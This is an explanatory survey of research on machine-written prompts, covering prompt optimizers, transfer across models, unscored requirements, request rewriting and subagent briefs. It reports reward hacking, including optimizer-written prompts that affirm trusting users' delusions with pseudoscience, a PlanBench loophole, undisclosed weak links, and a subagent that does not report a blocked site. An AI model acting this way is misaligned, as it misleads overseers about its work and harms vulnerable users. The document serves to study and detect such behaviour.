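It also bans "I guess" and "probably", and tells the target to write out every step, check the result, and assume that every problem is solvable. In effect, the target must keep working when it would otherwise have guessed. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which more reasoning effort raises accuracy, so such a rule had a good chance of working. The bank would probably not want this rule, because doubtful messages should go to staff.

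Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks. They compared these writers with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which read the same number of traces and wrote prompts for the same target. Each score is the target's average accuracy over ten prompts:

| Benchmark | RLPE writer | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 0.516 | 0.448 | 0.414 |
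| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 0.275 | 0.230 | 0.222 |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | 0.466 | 0.435 | 0.581 |
| JustLogic (deduction, not used in training) | 0.530–0.544 | 0.596 | 0.554 |

On Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the trained writers also beat GEPA and TextGrad, which both used GPT-5.6 Sol as their writer model and chose their final prompts on a validation set. But the RLPE writers had trained on about a thousand questions from each benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were given ten when writing alone. On JustLogic, which the trained writers had not trained on, all three still beat the untrained Qwen model's score of 0.500, so they had learned something general about writing prompts. GEPA, which could search for prompts on JustLogic itself, scored highest at 0.655.

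The original PlanBench task accepted any valid plan, however long. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 exploited this in many of their prompts, which told the target to put every block on the table and rebuild from there. Singhal and colleagues discovered the loophole only after training, so they tested all the writers on a version that accepts only the shortest plans. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 23.0 points on that version, Claude Opus 5 lost 20.3 and the RLPE writer lost 15.9.

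### Which questions carry a signal

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why choosing the training questions matters so much. Suppose a writer produces N prompts, and the target model answers one question M times with each. The prompts' scores will differ partly because some prompts are better and partly by luck. The expected variance of the scores, a measure of how far apart they are, has a term for each:

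expected variance = (N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

Here pₙ is the chance of a correct answer with prompt n, and p̄ is the average of these chances. The term before the plus sign comes from luck and shrinks as M grows. The term after it comes from the real difference between prompts, which the writer can learn from. If two prompts have success rates of 50% and 60%, the first term is 0.1225/M and the second is 0.0025. The target would have to answer the question 49 times with each prompt for the two terms to be equal.

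Scoring prompts on more questions reduces the effect of chance, but it can also shrink the real difference between the prompts' average scores. A prompt that helps with one mathematics problem may hurt with another, so the averages move closer together over many problems. Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write prompts using all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, and the training reward didn't rise.

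The p1 method estimates the real difference between prompts for every small subset of questions and trains on a subset where that difference is large. Training on two of the 30 problems produced prompts that raised the target's accuracy on the 2025 competition from 47.03% to 54.01%, while training on all 30 gave 47.24%. The best prompt from the two-problem training tells the target to think aloud, including doubts and dead ends, and has little to do with the two problems.

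The choice of problems still mattered a lot. Another highly ranked pair gave 50.10%, and training on a single problem gave 47.81% or 44.95%, depending on the problem. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows strict instructions about its output, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with the rest. Training on all 64 questions raised accuracy from 35.03% to 39.46%, while training on four raised it only to 35.71%. A small selection is therefore useful mainly when different prompts work best for different questions. The bank's messages may be more like IFBench, since the same sorting rules apply to all of them.

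### Changing the target model

A trained writer would be more useful if it could also write for models it had not trained with. Singhal and colleagues gave their Enigmata writer fresh traces from five other target models and had it write ten prompts for each. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, compared with the plain prompt:

| Target model | Average of ten prompts |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
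| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

Only a bigger model from the same family as the training target gained much on average. The best of the ten prompts raised GPT-5 nano's score by 8.5 points and Gemma's by 2.8, but Singhal and colleagues picked it by its test score, so luck inflates those figures.

Per-query advice transferred better to other models in tests by Asawa and colleagues. Their model for writing advice on review length, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.433 to 0.836. That advice amounts to a word count, which any capable model can follow. RLPE's prompts are meant to correct one model's reasoning habits, which another model may not share.

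Reusing a finished prompt on a different model is less reliable still. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.5 points from prompts written from a model's own attempts and 1.3 from prompts made for another model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers raised average accuracy and 16 lowered it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4%. If the bank changes its model, it should test the old prompt again and probably write a new one.

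### Can the gains compound?

Singhal and colleagues tested whether models could further improve prompts they had already written. They gave each model its own ten prompts, with fresh traces, and had it revise each prompt once. Nearly all the gains were under 3 points. The exception was the untrained Qwen model on PlanBench, which gained about 9 points from a weak start.

The RLPE writer improved another model's weak prompts more than its own. When each writer revised the untrained model's Enigmata prompts, the RLPE writer, which had never trained on revision, raised the score by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. Its revised prompts still scored only about 0.50, slightly below the 0.516 the RLPE writer reached when writing from scratch. It had mostly raised weak prompts to its own usual level, which may be why it improved its own prompts so little.

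The gains could compound only if a better prompt made the writer better at the next revision. That couldn't happen here, because the prompt went to the target model while the writer kept the same weights and metaprompt. The result suggests that a fixed writer soon runs out of improvements. Hu and Tang similarly found that most of the gain came in the first round. The result doesn't show what would happen if a writer improved its own metaprompt or kept training on its own results, and a single round can't rule out slow progress over many rounds.

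Training a writer specifically to revise prompts helps. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the writer for the change in score after a revision, so raising a prompt from 30% to 60% earns more than letting one fall from 80% to 70%. The 4-billion-parameter writer revised prompts for database queries over several rounds and could return to earlier versions. The model using the prompts reached 67.3% accuracy, compared with 65.2% when GPT-5 revised them and 62.2% when the same small writer did so without this training.

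*Write, Execute, Refine* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a compounding process because it trains the writer in phases on revisions of its own earlier output. The writer produces instructions for an agent that uses tools. On two benchmarks, the trained writer's instructions raised the agent's success rate by 7.80 and 6.06 points compared with no instructions, while the untrained writer's instructions lowered it. However, the agent's weights never change, and every phase depends on a program that checks whether the agent succeeded.

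A model can also keep revising a prompt when there is no failure to correct. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own system prompt, typically replacing about 30% of the distinct words each time, while the length stayed stable. In round 50 it kept the prompt's eight-section structure and only swapped section labels and adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced" and "Pioneering" for "Innovative", but described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

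## Checking a machine-written prompt before using it

A prompt usually has to do more than its score measures. The bank's prompt might tell the target model to reply with a single label, leave doubtful messages to staff and never repeat an account number. If the score counts only correct labels, a prompt optimizer can undermine the other instructions without lowering the score. The bank has to check those instructions separately, because grading its set-aside test messages with the same score function won't reveal the problem.

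### Requirements the score ignores

In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) measured this kind of damage. They preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests before the main runs, though in their own code repository and not with an outside registry. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad 54 times in total, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the writer model and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. The tasks were HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

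For the two sets of questions, the starting prompt required a single JSON object (labelled fields that other programs can read) and nothing else. The answer could be at most 20 words long and had to be "UNANSWERABLE" if the supplied text did not contain enough information. On HotpotQA, the model also had to cite the titles of the paragraphs it relied on. The optimizers received only the share of exactly right answers, while a program checked the other requirements.

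Han and Kim compared the answers to each test question before and after optimization. A new violation is an answer that met a requirement under the starting prompt and broke it under the optimized one, and a repair is the reverse. They combined the two:

net regression = (new violations − repairs) / number of test questions

In 27 runs, the optimizers worked only on accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, while valid citations showed a net regression of 10.7 to 41.6 points. All three optimizers damaged requirements that the score did not measure, by the criterion Han and Kim fixed in advance. The model appeared to have become better at answering but much worse at citing its sources.

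However, violations of the citation, length and "UNANSWERABLE" rules rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim had limited each answer to 200 tokens, the small pieces in which a model produces text. Many answers under the optimized prompts reached the limit before the JSON object appeared. These answers had no citations and no final reply, so Han and Kim counted them as breaking every requirement that applied. Of the 1,110 new citation violations, 1,092 were answers without a readable JSON object. Every unreadable answer in the two question sets was exactly 200 tokens long.

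Han and Kim then ran the same HotpotQA prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA | Token limit | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right answers | 200 | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| | 1,024 | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Answers with no readable object | 200 | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| | 1,024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations, in points | 200 | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
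| | 1,024 | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

With enough room to finish, the model cited slightly better than before and recognized unanswerable questions about as often as it had under the starting prompt. Under the short limit, MIPROv2's prompts had seemed to cut the recognition rate from 89.3% to 22.2%, but at the higher limit it was 90.4%. The short limit had also distorted the comparison between the three optimizers. MIPROv2 moved from the lowest accuracy to the highest when the limit was raised.

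One violation remained at the higher limit. With the optimized prompts, the model wrote reasoning before the JSON object in 25.7% to 62.2% of answers, depending on the optimizer, compared with 2.7% with the starting prompt. Yet the optimized prompts usually still contained the instruction to output only the object. Across all the requirements, Han and Kim found the key phrase in the optimized prompt in 61 of 63 cases. The presence of an instruction is therefore poor evidence that the model will follow it, since other parts of the prompt may counteract it.

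The score function barely penalized this breach. It took the first JSON object in the answer, so reasoning before the object lowered the score only if the answer hit the length limit. The reasoning probably helped with questions that draw on several documents, although Han and Kim didn't test this separately. Even with the short limit, the extra right answers outweighed those lost to the cut-off.

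Whether the breach matters depends on the program that reads the answers. The starting prompt didn't produce strictly valid output either, because the model usually put the object inside a code fence, a pair of markers that a program can easily remove. A paragraph of reasoning is harder to handle, and a strict program would reject the whole answer. The bank should therefore test the new prompt with its real software and output limit, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong labels so that one technical fault isn't mistaken for several labelling errors.

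The optimized prompts did little apparent harm on the other two tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, no answers were cut off, and the model became slightly better at recognizing unanswerable questions. On IFEval, the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, which left little to gain. All of these results come from one target model and short searches of one to ten prompts each. Han and Kim thought of the explanation that answers were being cut off only after seeing the results, but the rerun tested it directly.

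They also tried two safeguards. The first compared the best prompts from each run with the starting prompt on validation questions, and rejected any that did worse on any requirement. On HotpotQA it rejected all 21 optimized candidates, which eliminated the whole gain in accuracy. The rule was too strict for so few questions. A single changed answer could disqualify a prompt, and in three runs the starting prompt failed when compared with itself. A better tolerance would allow for chance variation, which the bank can estimate by running its old prompt twice.

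During the search, the second safeguard gave a score of zero to any answer that broke a requirement. With GEPA, the share of strictly valid answers rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, but accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. Accuracy remained about seven points lower when Han and Kim raised the token limit. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time. If the bank's software can pick the label out of a longer answer, letting the model include its reasoning may be better than forbidding it.

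### The model that will run the prompt

A gain measured on one model also may not carry over to another. Averages from earlier studies suggested that a prompt loses some of its value on another model, but individual losses can be much larger. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports a severe case in grammar correction. A prompt optimized for Qwen3-8B raised that model's score from 50.74 to 52.28, while one optimized for Gemini lowered it to 23.64 because Qwen missed far more of the errors it was supposed to correct. Many other transfers in the study worked well, so nobody could have assumed in advance that this one would fail.

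How much a prompt improves the model it was optimized for is a poor guide to how well it will work on other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, the prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the accuracy of five of the seven other models. The prompt optimized for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves, improved all seven other models, though Jev solved fewer than a tenth of the puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.59% with Jev's prompt, more than the 16.28% it averaged with the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself.

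A prompt also doesn't necessarily transfer well between models that make the same mistakes. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* tested this with four small models. A prompt from another model corrected 47.3% of the mistakes that only the recipient had made, but only 21.3% of those that both models had made. Transfer also depended on the type of task. When the models had to predict whether a program would fail, borrowed prompts raised scores by 4.4 points on average, compared with 6.0 for a model's own prompt. When they had to work out a program's input, borrowed prompts lowered scores by 0.7 points, while a model's own prompt raised them by 3.5.

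A similar overall score can also hide changes in individual answers. *Surrogate Fidelity* examined 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. When models used prompts borrowed from other models, they gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the questions, so about 38 answers changed, although average accuracy barely moved. If the bank compares only overall scores, it might not notice that the new prompt sorts messages about replacement cards better and reports of fraud worse. It should look at the messages whose labels changed, especially those that the old prompt got right.

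Even prompts from the same optimizer can differ in how well they transfer to another model. *APO-DD* (2026), a paper on sorting group-chat messages into separate conversations, moved several optimized systems from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B. Some still helped, but others did worse than the starting prompt, although they had consistently improved results on Qwen.

Optimizing on the right model does not guarantee a gain either, particularly when that model already does well. In the chess tests, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 31.7% of puzzles before optimization, nearly the highest share of the eight models, and none of the six optimizers raised its average. One optimizer, which adds examples of solved puzzles to the prompt, lowered Luna's average to 23.2% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's from 26.3% to 32.4%.

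Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found a similar reversal in business tasks at the software company SAP. They used TextGrad to optimize instructions for five anonymized models. On one task, answering customers' questions as a consultant would, the model that scored highest before optimization fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. The other four gained between 5.7 and 10.8 points, so the original leader finished last. They ran each optimization only once, and this task had only 74 test examples, so a repeat might give a different order.

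The SAP task closest to the bank's was sorting requests to a digital assistant into three types. Optimization helped very little on that task. The largest gain was 1.9 points, or three of the 158 test requests, and two of the five models didn't improve at all. Across all eight tasks, the models' rankings before and after optimization were only weakly related, so if the bank is still choosing a model, it should optimize a prompt for each candidate before comparing them.

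The test also needs to resemble the real job. The chess researchers had three models use their improved prompts to play against Stockfish, a strong chess program, from ordinary opening positions. Flash Lite had gained more than seven points on puzzles, but its average mistake per move shrank only from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn. Move quality did not improve by a statistically significant amount for any of the three models. Unlike puzzles, many positions in a game have no decisive move to find. Similarly, a prompt that sorts short, tidy messages well may work less well on long complaints that raise several issues.

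### Protecting the scores and feedback

A prompt optimizer keeps whatever scores well, so anyone who can change the scores can influence the prompt. Research presented at EACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found that corrupted scores can lead an optimizer to write unsafe prompts. This can happen even when the target model's developers have trained it carefully and the optimizer works as designed.

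Melcer and colleagues found that false answers in the feedback did little harm, but those answers belonged to separate science questions and puzzles, and may have offered no simple rule that a prompt could teach. A corrupted score is more dangerous when it consistently rewards a habit, such as agreeing with whatever the customer believes, because one sentence in a prompt can produce that habit everywhere.

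The bank's risk depends on where its feedback comes from. Labels from its trained staff are harder for an outsider to alter than ratings that customers submit through a website. The bank should control who can change labels, scores and written comments, and keep a record of those changes. It should also keep some trusted test messages that the feedback system cannot access. If a prompt's results improve on the incoming ratings but get worse on those messages, the bank should investigate the ratings before running the optimizer again.

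### Reading the prompt for reward hacking

A score can reward the wrong behaviour even if nobody has tampered with it, because its designers may have left a loophole by accident. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the loophole, but what the model learns is spread across its weights, where people can't easily read it. A prompt optimizer has to put what it finds into words, which people can read.

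*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested whether machine-written prompts reveal reward hacking. Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with deliberately flawed scores and ran GEPA on each. The target was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the writer model was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, they trained the same Qwen model on the same flawed scores with reinforcement learning.

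The first task used multiple-choice questions. Half of them contained a hint, such as fake grading code, that pointed to a wrong answer. The score rewarded the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest, so the target could score highest by following hints when they appeared and answering honestly otherwise.

In the second task, simulated users asked about delusional or far-fetched ideas, such as that the same black car was following them everywhere. Each message included summaries of earlier conversations, which showed whether the user trusted AI without question or tended to check its advice. The score rewarded agreeing with the idea when the user was trusting, and giving a sensible reply with a realistic explanation and some empathy when the user was skeptical.

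The third task was a word game in which the target had to link two words through a chain where each neighbouring pair occurs in a common phrase, then list as many reasons as possible why its links might be invalid. Another model read the whole reply before grading the chain, so pointing out a weak link could lower the score. This gave the target an incentive to leave out the criticism the task asked for.

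GEPA's prompts often described these exploits openly. One prompt for the second task told the target to sort users into "The Believer" and "The Skeptic" by signs such as following AI advice without consulting anyone. The target was to confirm a believer's idea enthusiastically, with support from quantum physics or parapsychology, and never cast doubt on it. It was to tell a skeptic with the same idea that there was no credible evidence and that a doctor or therapist might help. With this prompt, Qwen agreed with the delusional ideas of trusting users 92% of the time.

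The prompt got 0.83 out of 1 on the flawed score, but only 0.46 on a second score that rewarded giving everyone the sensible reply. A company looking at the first number would see a success, but anyone who read the prompt would see that it singled out the people least likely to check what the AI told them.

Biddulph and Carroll took the cases where the model had hacked and used GPT-5 to judge whether the exploit was stated in the prompt, for GEPA, or in the chain of thought, for models trained with reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Two people checked 120 of these and related judgements. They agreed with the judging models on 88% of the labels and with each other on 93%.

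In all three tasks, among models that hacked often, the exploit appeared more consistently in the prompts than in the reasoning. When models trained with reinforcement learning flattered trusting users in at least 80% of possible cases, GPT-5 found the strategy in about 45% of their reasoning. Claude Opus 5 judged a sample more generously and would have put the figure near 75%, still clearly below the figure for the prompts. In the word game, the models' reasoning almost never included avoiding self-criticism. These exploits are simple enough for a model to carry out without reasoning about them, so its reasoning may show no sign of the hack.

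The writer models had seemed reluctant to suggest reward hacks, probably because of their safety training, so most of the GEPA runs used an altered metaprompt that explicitly asked for them. This complicates the results, because it would be unsurprising for a writer model to describe hacks clearly when asked for them. With the ordinary metaprompt, the results for the multiple-choice questions were nearly the same. But in each of the other two tasks, only one ordinary run produced prompts that led to hacking in more than 60% of possible cases. In the word game, the prompts from that run revealed the exploit in 32% of the hacked cases, compared with 93% when Biddulph and Carroll had asked for hacks.

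The evidence is therefore strongest for deliberate searches for loopholes. The bank could run one to test its score function before the real search, by asking the writer model to raise the score by any means, including improper ones. If the resulting prompt exploits a loophole, the bank should not use that prompt, but it can fix the score function and start again.

A target model doesn't always carry out a hack that its prompt openly describes. Depending on the task, 78% to 87% of the prompts that GPT-5 flagged led to hacking in at least 40% of possible cases. Many of the exceptions told Qwen to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, but the user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and Qwen didn't reliably obey the prompt. In one test, the flagged text was a real attempt at hacking that the user's instruction had made less effective. When Biddulph and Carroll removed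 that instruction, the average score rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

### Deleting the offending instructions

If an optimized prompt contains both useful advice and a hack, it may be possible to remove the hack and keep the advice. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitization. They had Gemini 3 Pro remove the parts of each prompt that could cause a named hack and leave the rest unchanged. Across the three tasks, hacking fell and the score for the behaviour they wanted rose. The flawed score also fell, as it should when a model stops exploiting it.

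In one prompt for the task with delusional ideas, Gemini deleted the signs of trust and skepticism and all the advice on agreeing with believers. The target was left with instructions to respond to everyone with empathy, state that there was no scientific evidence, explain possible psychological causes and suggest professional help. This version is much safer than the original but still not ideal. Biddulph and Carroll note that their preferred score was only a stand-in, and that always sending people to a professional would be undesirable in practice.

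The editor has to know what counts as a hack. In the word game, the rate of hacking fell from 47.0% to 24.7% when Gemini had a specific description of the exploit, but only to 43.4% when it had a general definition. Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because its input didn't include the user's request for criticism, which would have shown that they were wrong. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

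A bank employee could do this editing, and would know what the prompt is for. The employee should read the prompt alongside a few real messages and the original requirements. For example, an instruction to choose a label without comment may be reasonable, unless the bank also wants the model to flag uncertain labels.

Longer prompts are harder to check. *PrefPO* (2026) found that existing optimizers could make prompts up to 14.7 times as long as the original, or fill them with repetition. It also examined "prompt hacking", in which an optimizer games the criteria used to evaluate its prompts. PrefPO's method compares two prompts and revises only the one that a model prefers less. The paper suggests that this leads to smaller edits and gives both problems fewer chances to build up, but it did not establish the cause. Only 16 people rated readability, and they often disagreed, while hacking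 was judged only by a model.

Long prompts also cost more, since the target model processes them with every request. In the software engineering tests, GEPA added an average of 701 tokens to the starting prompt, while the method that summarized lessons from reasoning traces added 56, and their average accuracy was almost identical. The largest gain in the chess study came from prompts that averaged 930 characters, shorter than the best prompts for most of the other models.

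Biddulph and Carroll developed a way to find which parts of a long prompt matter. A model divides the prompt into small pieces and proposes pieces to remove. The method then scores the target with each shortened version and keeps the versions that score best for their length. One prompt, which told Qwen to obey fake grading code, shrank from 742 characters to 208, keeping only that instruction and the answer format. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

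In all three tasks, prompts cut to less than half their length could still state the exploit and keep at least 95% of the original score. Shortening a prompt before reading it therefore saves effort and makes the source of its score clearer. The bank must then rerun its other checks, because shortening could remove a sentence about protecting account numbers if that sentence adds nothing to the score.

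### When reading the prompt is not enough

Deleting the main description of a hack can leave behind wording that still encourages it. In one of the multiple-choice tests, a prompt described Qwen as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script, and that description alone made it copy the answer from the fake code more often. Another prompt told it to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice such odd instructions, but they did not test this.

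Two instructions can also cause a problem that neither describes. In an early version of the word game, GEPA sometimes produced prompts that forbade weak links and also required every chain to have exactly three words. When Qwen couldn't do both, it typically used a weak link without disclosing it. The prompts contained no instruction to hide mistakes, so looking for one would not have revealed the problem.

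The prompt may also leave out a hack because the target model already does it. The same early version asked for criticism less forcefully, and Qwen rarely criticized its own answers under any prompt, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to get that behavior. This matters for the bank because reading the prompt can reveal what the optimizer added, but not every bad habit the target already had.

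A clean prompt is even weaker evidence about a model trained with reinforcement learning. In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the reward achieved by reinforcement learning, so the training may have taught the model something that GEPA never found or that the target couldn't do from instructions alone. Showing GEPA the trained model's answers narrowed the gap significantly in the word game, but a prompt that copied some of the behaviour would still not fully describe what the model had learned.

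The results also cover only one target model and hacks that need no written reasoning. For more complicated exploits, such as those in programming tasks, Biddulph and Carroll expect a model's reasoning to reveal about as much as an optimized prompt would. Checking a prompt by reading it also requires readable text, and some search methods, such as RLPrompt, can produce apparently random strings that still change a model's behaviour.

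Reading a prompt provides good evidence when it reveals a clear instruction to exploit the score, especially if removing that instruction lowers the score and improves the behaviour. The PlanBench prompts that told the target model to put every block on the table are another example. Their scores fell once only the shortest plans counted.

Finding no such instruction is much weaker evidence. The bank still needs to check the target's answers in cases where cheating would raise the grade, and to grade them in a way that the same trick can't influence. Biddulph and Carroll did this in the word game by removing all the commentary from Qwen's answers and grading the chains again, so that Qwen's claim that every link was valid could no longer sway the grader.

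## Rewriting requests and briefing other agents

The bank can test its sorting prompt in advance because it will use the same one on thousands of messages. Many machine-written prompts get no such test. A model writes them for a single request, another model acts on them seconds later, and usually nobody has a correct answer to score them against. This happens when a model rewrites a user's request before passing it on, or when an agent splits a job into parts and writes instructions for the agents that will do them.

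### Rewriting the user's request

OpenAI's image tool has a chat model rewrite each request for a separate image model. *Image generation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The rewritten prompt puts the scarf on the otter, describes both animals as cute and friendly, and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style". The request mentioned no style, and it could also have meant that the cat had the scarf. A user who meant that would get the wrong image, even if the image model followed its prompt exactly.

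Such additions often help, though. An image model may draw a cherry tree in winter with spring blossoms because the prompt doesn't mention bare branches. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, had a 32-billion-parameter model rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model. On prompts whose content the model had to infer, such as the winter tree, rewriting raised the share of requirements that the image met from 37.7% to 50.8%. On prompts that only needed more detail, the share rose from 69.3% to 72.1%. With rewriting, each image took 1.64 times as long to produce. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter achieved only about two thirds of the larger gain.

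An older experiment found that rewriting can also hinder the user. DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI image model, by default sent every prompt through GPT-4, which typically added detail. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested this in December 2023 on 1,893 people, who had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to copy a picture as closely as possible. They randomly assigned each person to the older DALL-E 2, to DALL-E 3 with rewriting, or to DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone, which reduced the rewriting but did not eliminate it. The participants did not know that a model might change their words.

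A program rated how similar each image was to the target. Without rewriting, DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2, a modest difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. With rewriting, it scored only 0.0069 higher, so GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the gain. Jahani and colleagues also ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 and found that the better model accounted for only about half of the original gain. The rest came from people adapting to DALL-E 3, partly by writing 24% longer prompts. Hidden rewriting probably makes it harder for users to learn which prompts work, since the image doesn't show the effect of their own words.

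In a second experiment, in mid-2025, 1,857 people designed logos from short descriptions, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont. Rewriting raised quality, as judged by a small OpenAI model, by 3.2%, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's tool now uses newer image models, so neither experiment's figure should be applied to it directly.

Rewriting a request is most useful when the request implies the missing details, and riskiest when only the user knows them. In one experiment, the missing details could be inferred from the request, such as the bare branches of a cherry tree in winter. In another, GPT-4 could not see the picture that people were trying to copy, so any detail it added was a guess.

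A rewriter can also change what the user did say. *Maestro* (2025) describes a system that improves images over several rounds, and reports that a model given a fantastical request may treat it as illogical and "fix" it. The system therefore compares the new prompt with the user's original words and corrects departures from them. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) reports that many rewriters also write far too much, adding invented details that drift from what the user wanted.

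The same problem matters more for research assistants, because a single request can start many minutes of searching. In ChatGPT's deep research feature, one model asks the user for missing details and writes a fuller prompt for the model that does the research (OpenAI, *Deep research*). Developers who use the research model directly have to add those steps themselves. A sample metaprompt that OpenAI (2025) published for them tells the writer model to include every detail the user gave, and to mark any necessary detail that is missing as open rather than invent it. For "help me plan a trip to france", the new prompt should therefore say that the budget is open. But the research model then tries to cover many possible trips, so its answer is longer and takes more time.

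Users can correct a bad rewrite only if they can see it. OpenAI's image tool returns the revised prompt to the developer in a separate field, but the user sees it only if the developer's product displays it. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that lists the requirements it has inferred and lets the user edit them before it makes the image. One participant said this showed "that the AI has understood what I am asking for".

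Abdulrahman and colleagues instead trained the image model's prompt encoder, the part that reads the prompt, to treat the original prompt as if it had been rewritten. This matched the rewriter on prompts that only needed detail and achieved 41% of the rewriter's gain on harder ones. It added almost no delay, but it leaves no rewritten text for anyone to check.

### What a brief has to contain

A lead agent, often called an orchestrator, has to divide a request among subagents and write each one a brief, which is normally all the subagent sees. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search, sends subagents to investigate different parts at the same time, and combines their findings.

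At first, Anthropic let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others did the same work on the supply chains of 2025. Nothing in the brief told any of them which years to cover or what the others were doing. Anthropic concluded that each brief needs four things:

- an objective;
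- an output format;
- guidance on which tools and sources to use;
- clear boundaries for the task.

Anthropic also had to tell the lead agent how many subagents to start, since early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question. The revised instructions call for one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

Later systems have similar requirements. The sample rules for programming work in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) require the exact files, question and stopping condition. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes another research system, adds that a subagent's report should cite its sources. The lead agent can't see how the subagent worked, so without sources it can't tell a well-supported finding from an invented one.

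Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. The team did especially well on broad searches, such as finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Such teams are expensive because they use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. In another test, which involved finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens.

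### How much of the request survives

Delegation helped much less in a test of smaller jobs. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four models for lists of simple facts, such as the years in which five books came out. Each model worked alone with web search, or as a lead agent that briefed copies of itself. Half the tests used facts from after the models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. The average shares of correct answers were:

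| Setup | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Lead agent that may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Lead agent that must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The subagents had the same search tool as the single agent, so lack of access can't explain the drop. Performance fell partly because lead agents added details to their briefs. When GPT-5 had to find the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told its subagent to find the year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The subagent correctly gave the song's year, 2015, which was the wrong answer to the user's question.

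Such additions are usually harmless when the model knows the subject. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified whether a title was a book, a film or something else, it was right 93% of the time for books from before the cutoff, but only 6% of the time for newer ones. A model working alone also makes bad guesses, but it sees the search results and can notice that they don't fit. A subagent has only the brief, and may not correct the mistake even when it finds contrary evidence. One subagent, asked to find a film called *The Calamity Club*, saw the 2026 novel of that name three times in its search results but still guessed 1913.

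Information also gets lost when subagents report back to the lead agent. When a website blocked access, an agent working alone still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for a lead agent that had to delegate. In one case, a lead agent sent a subagent to the World Bank's website, which refused it access. The subagent did not report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

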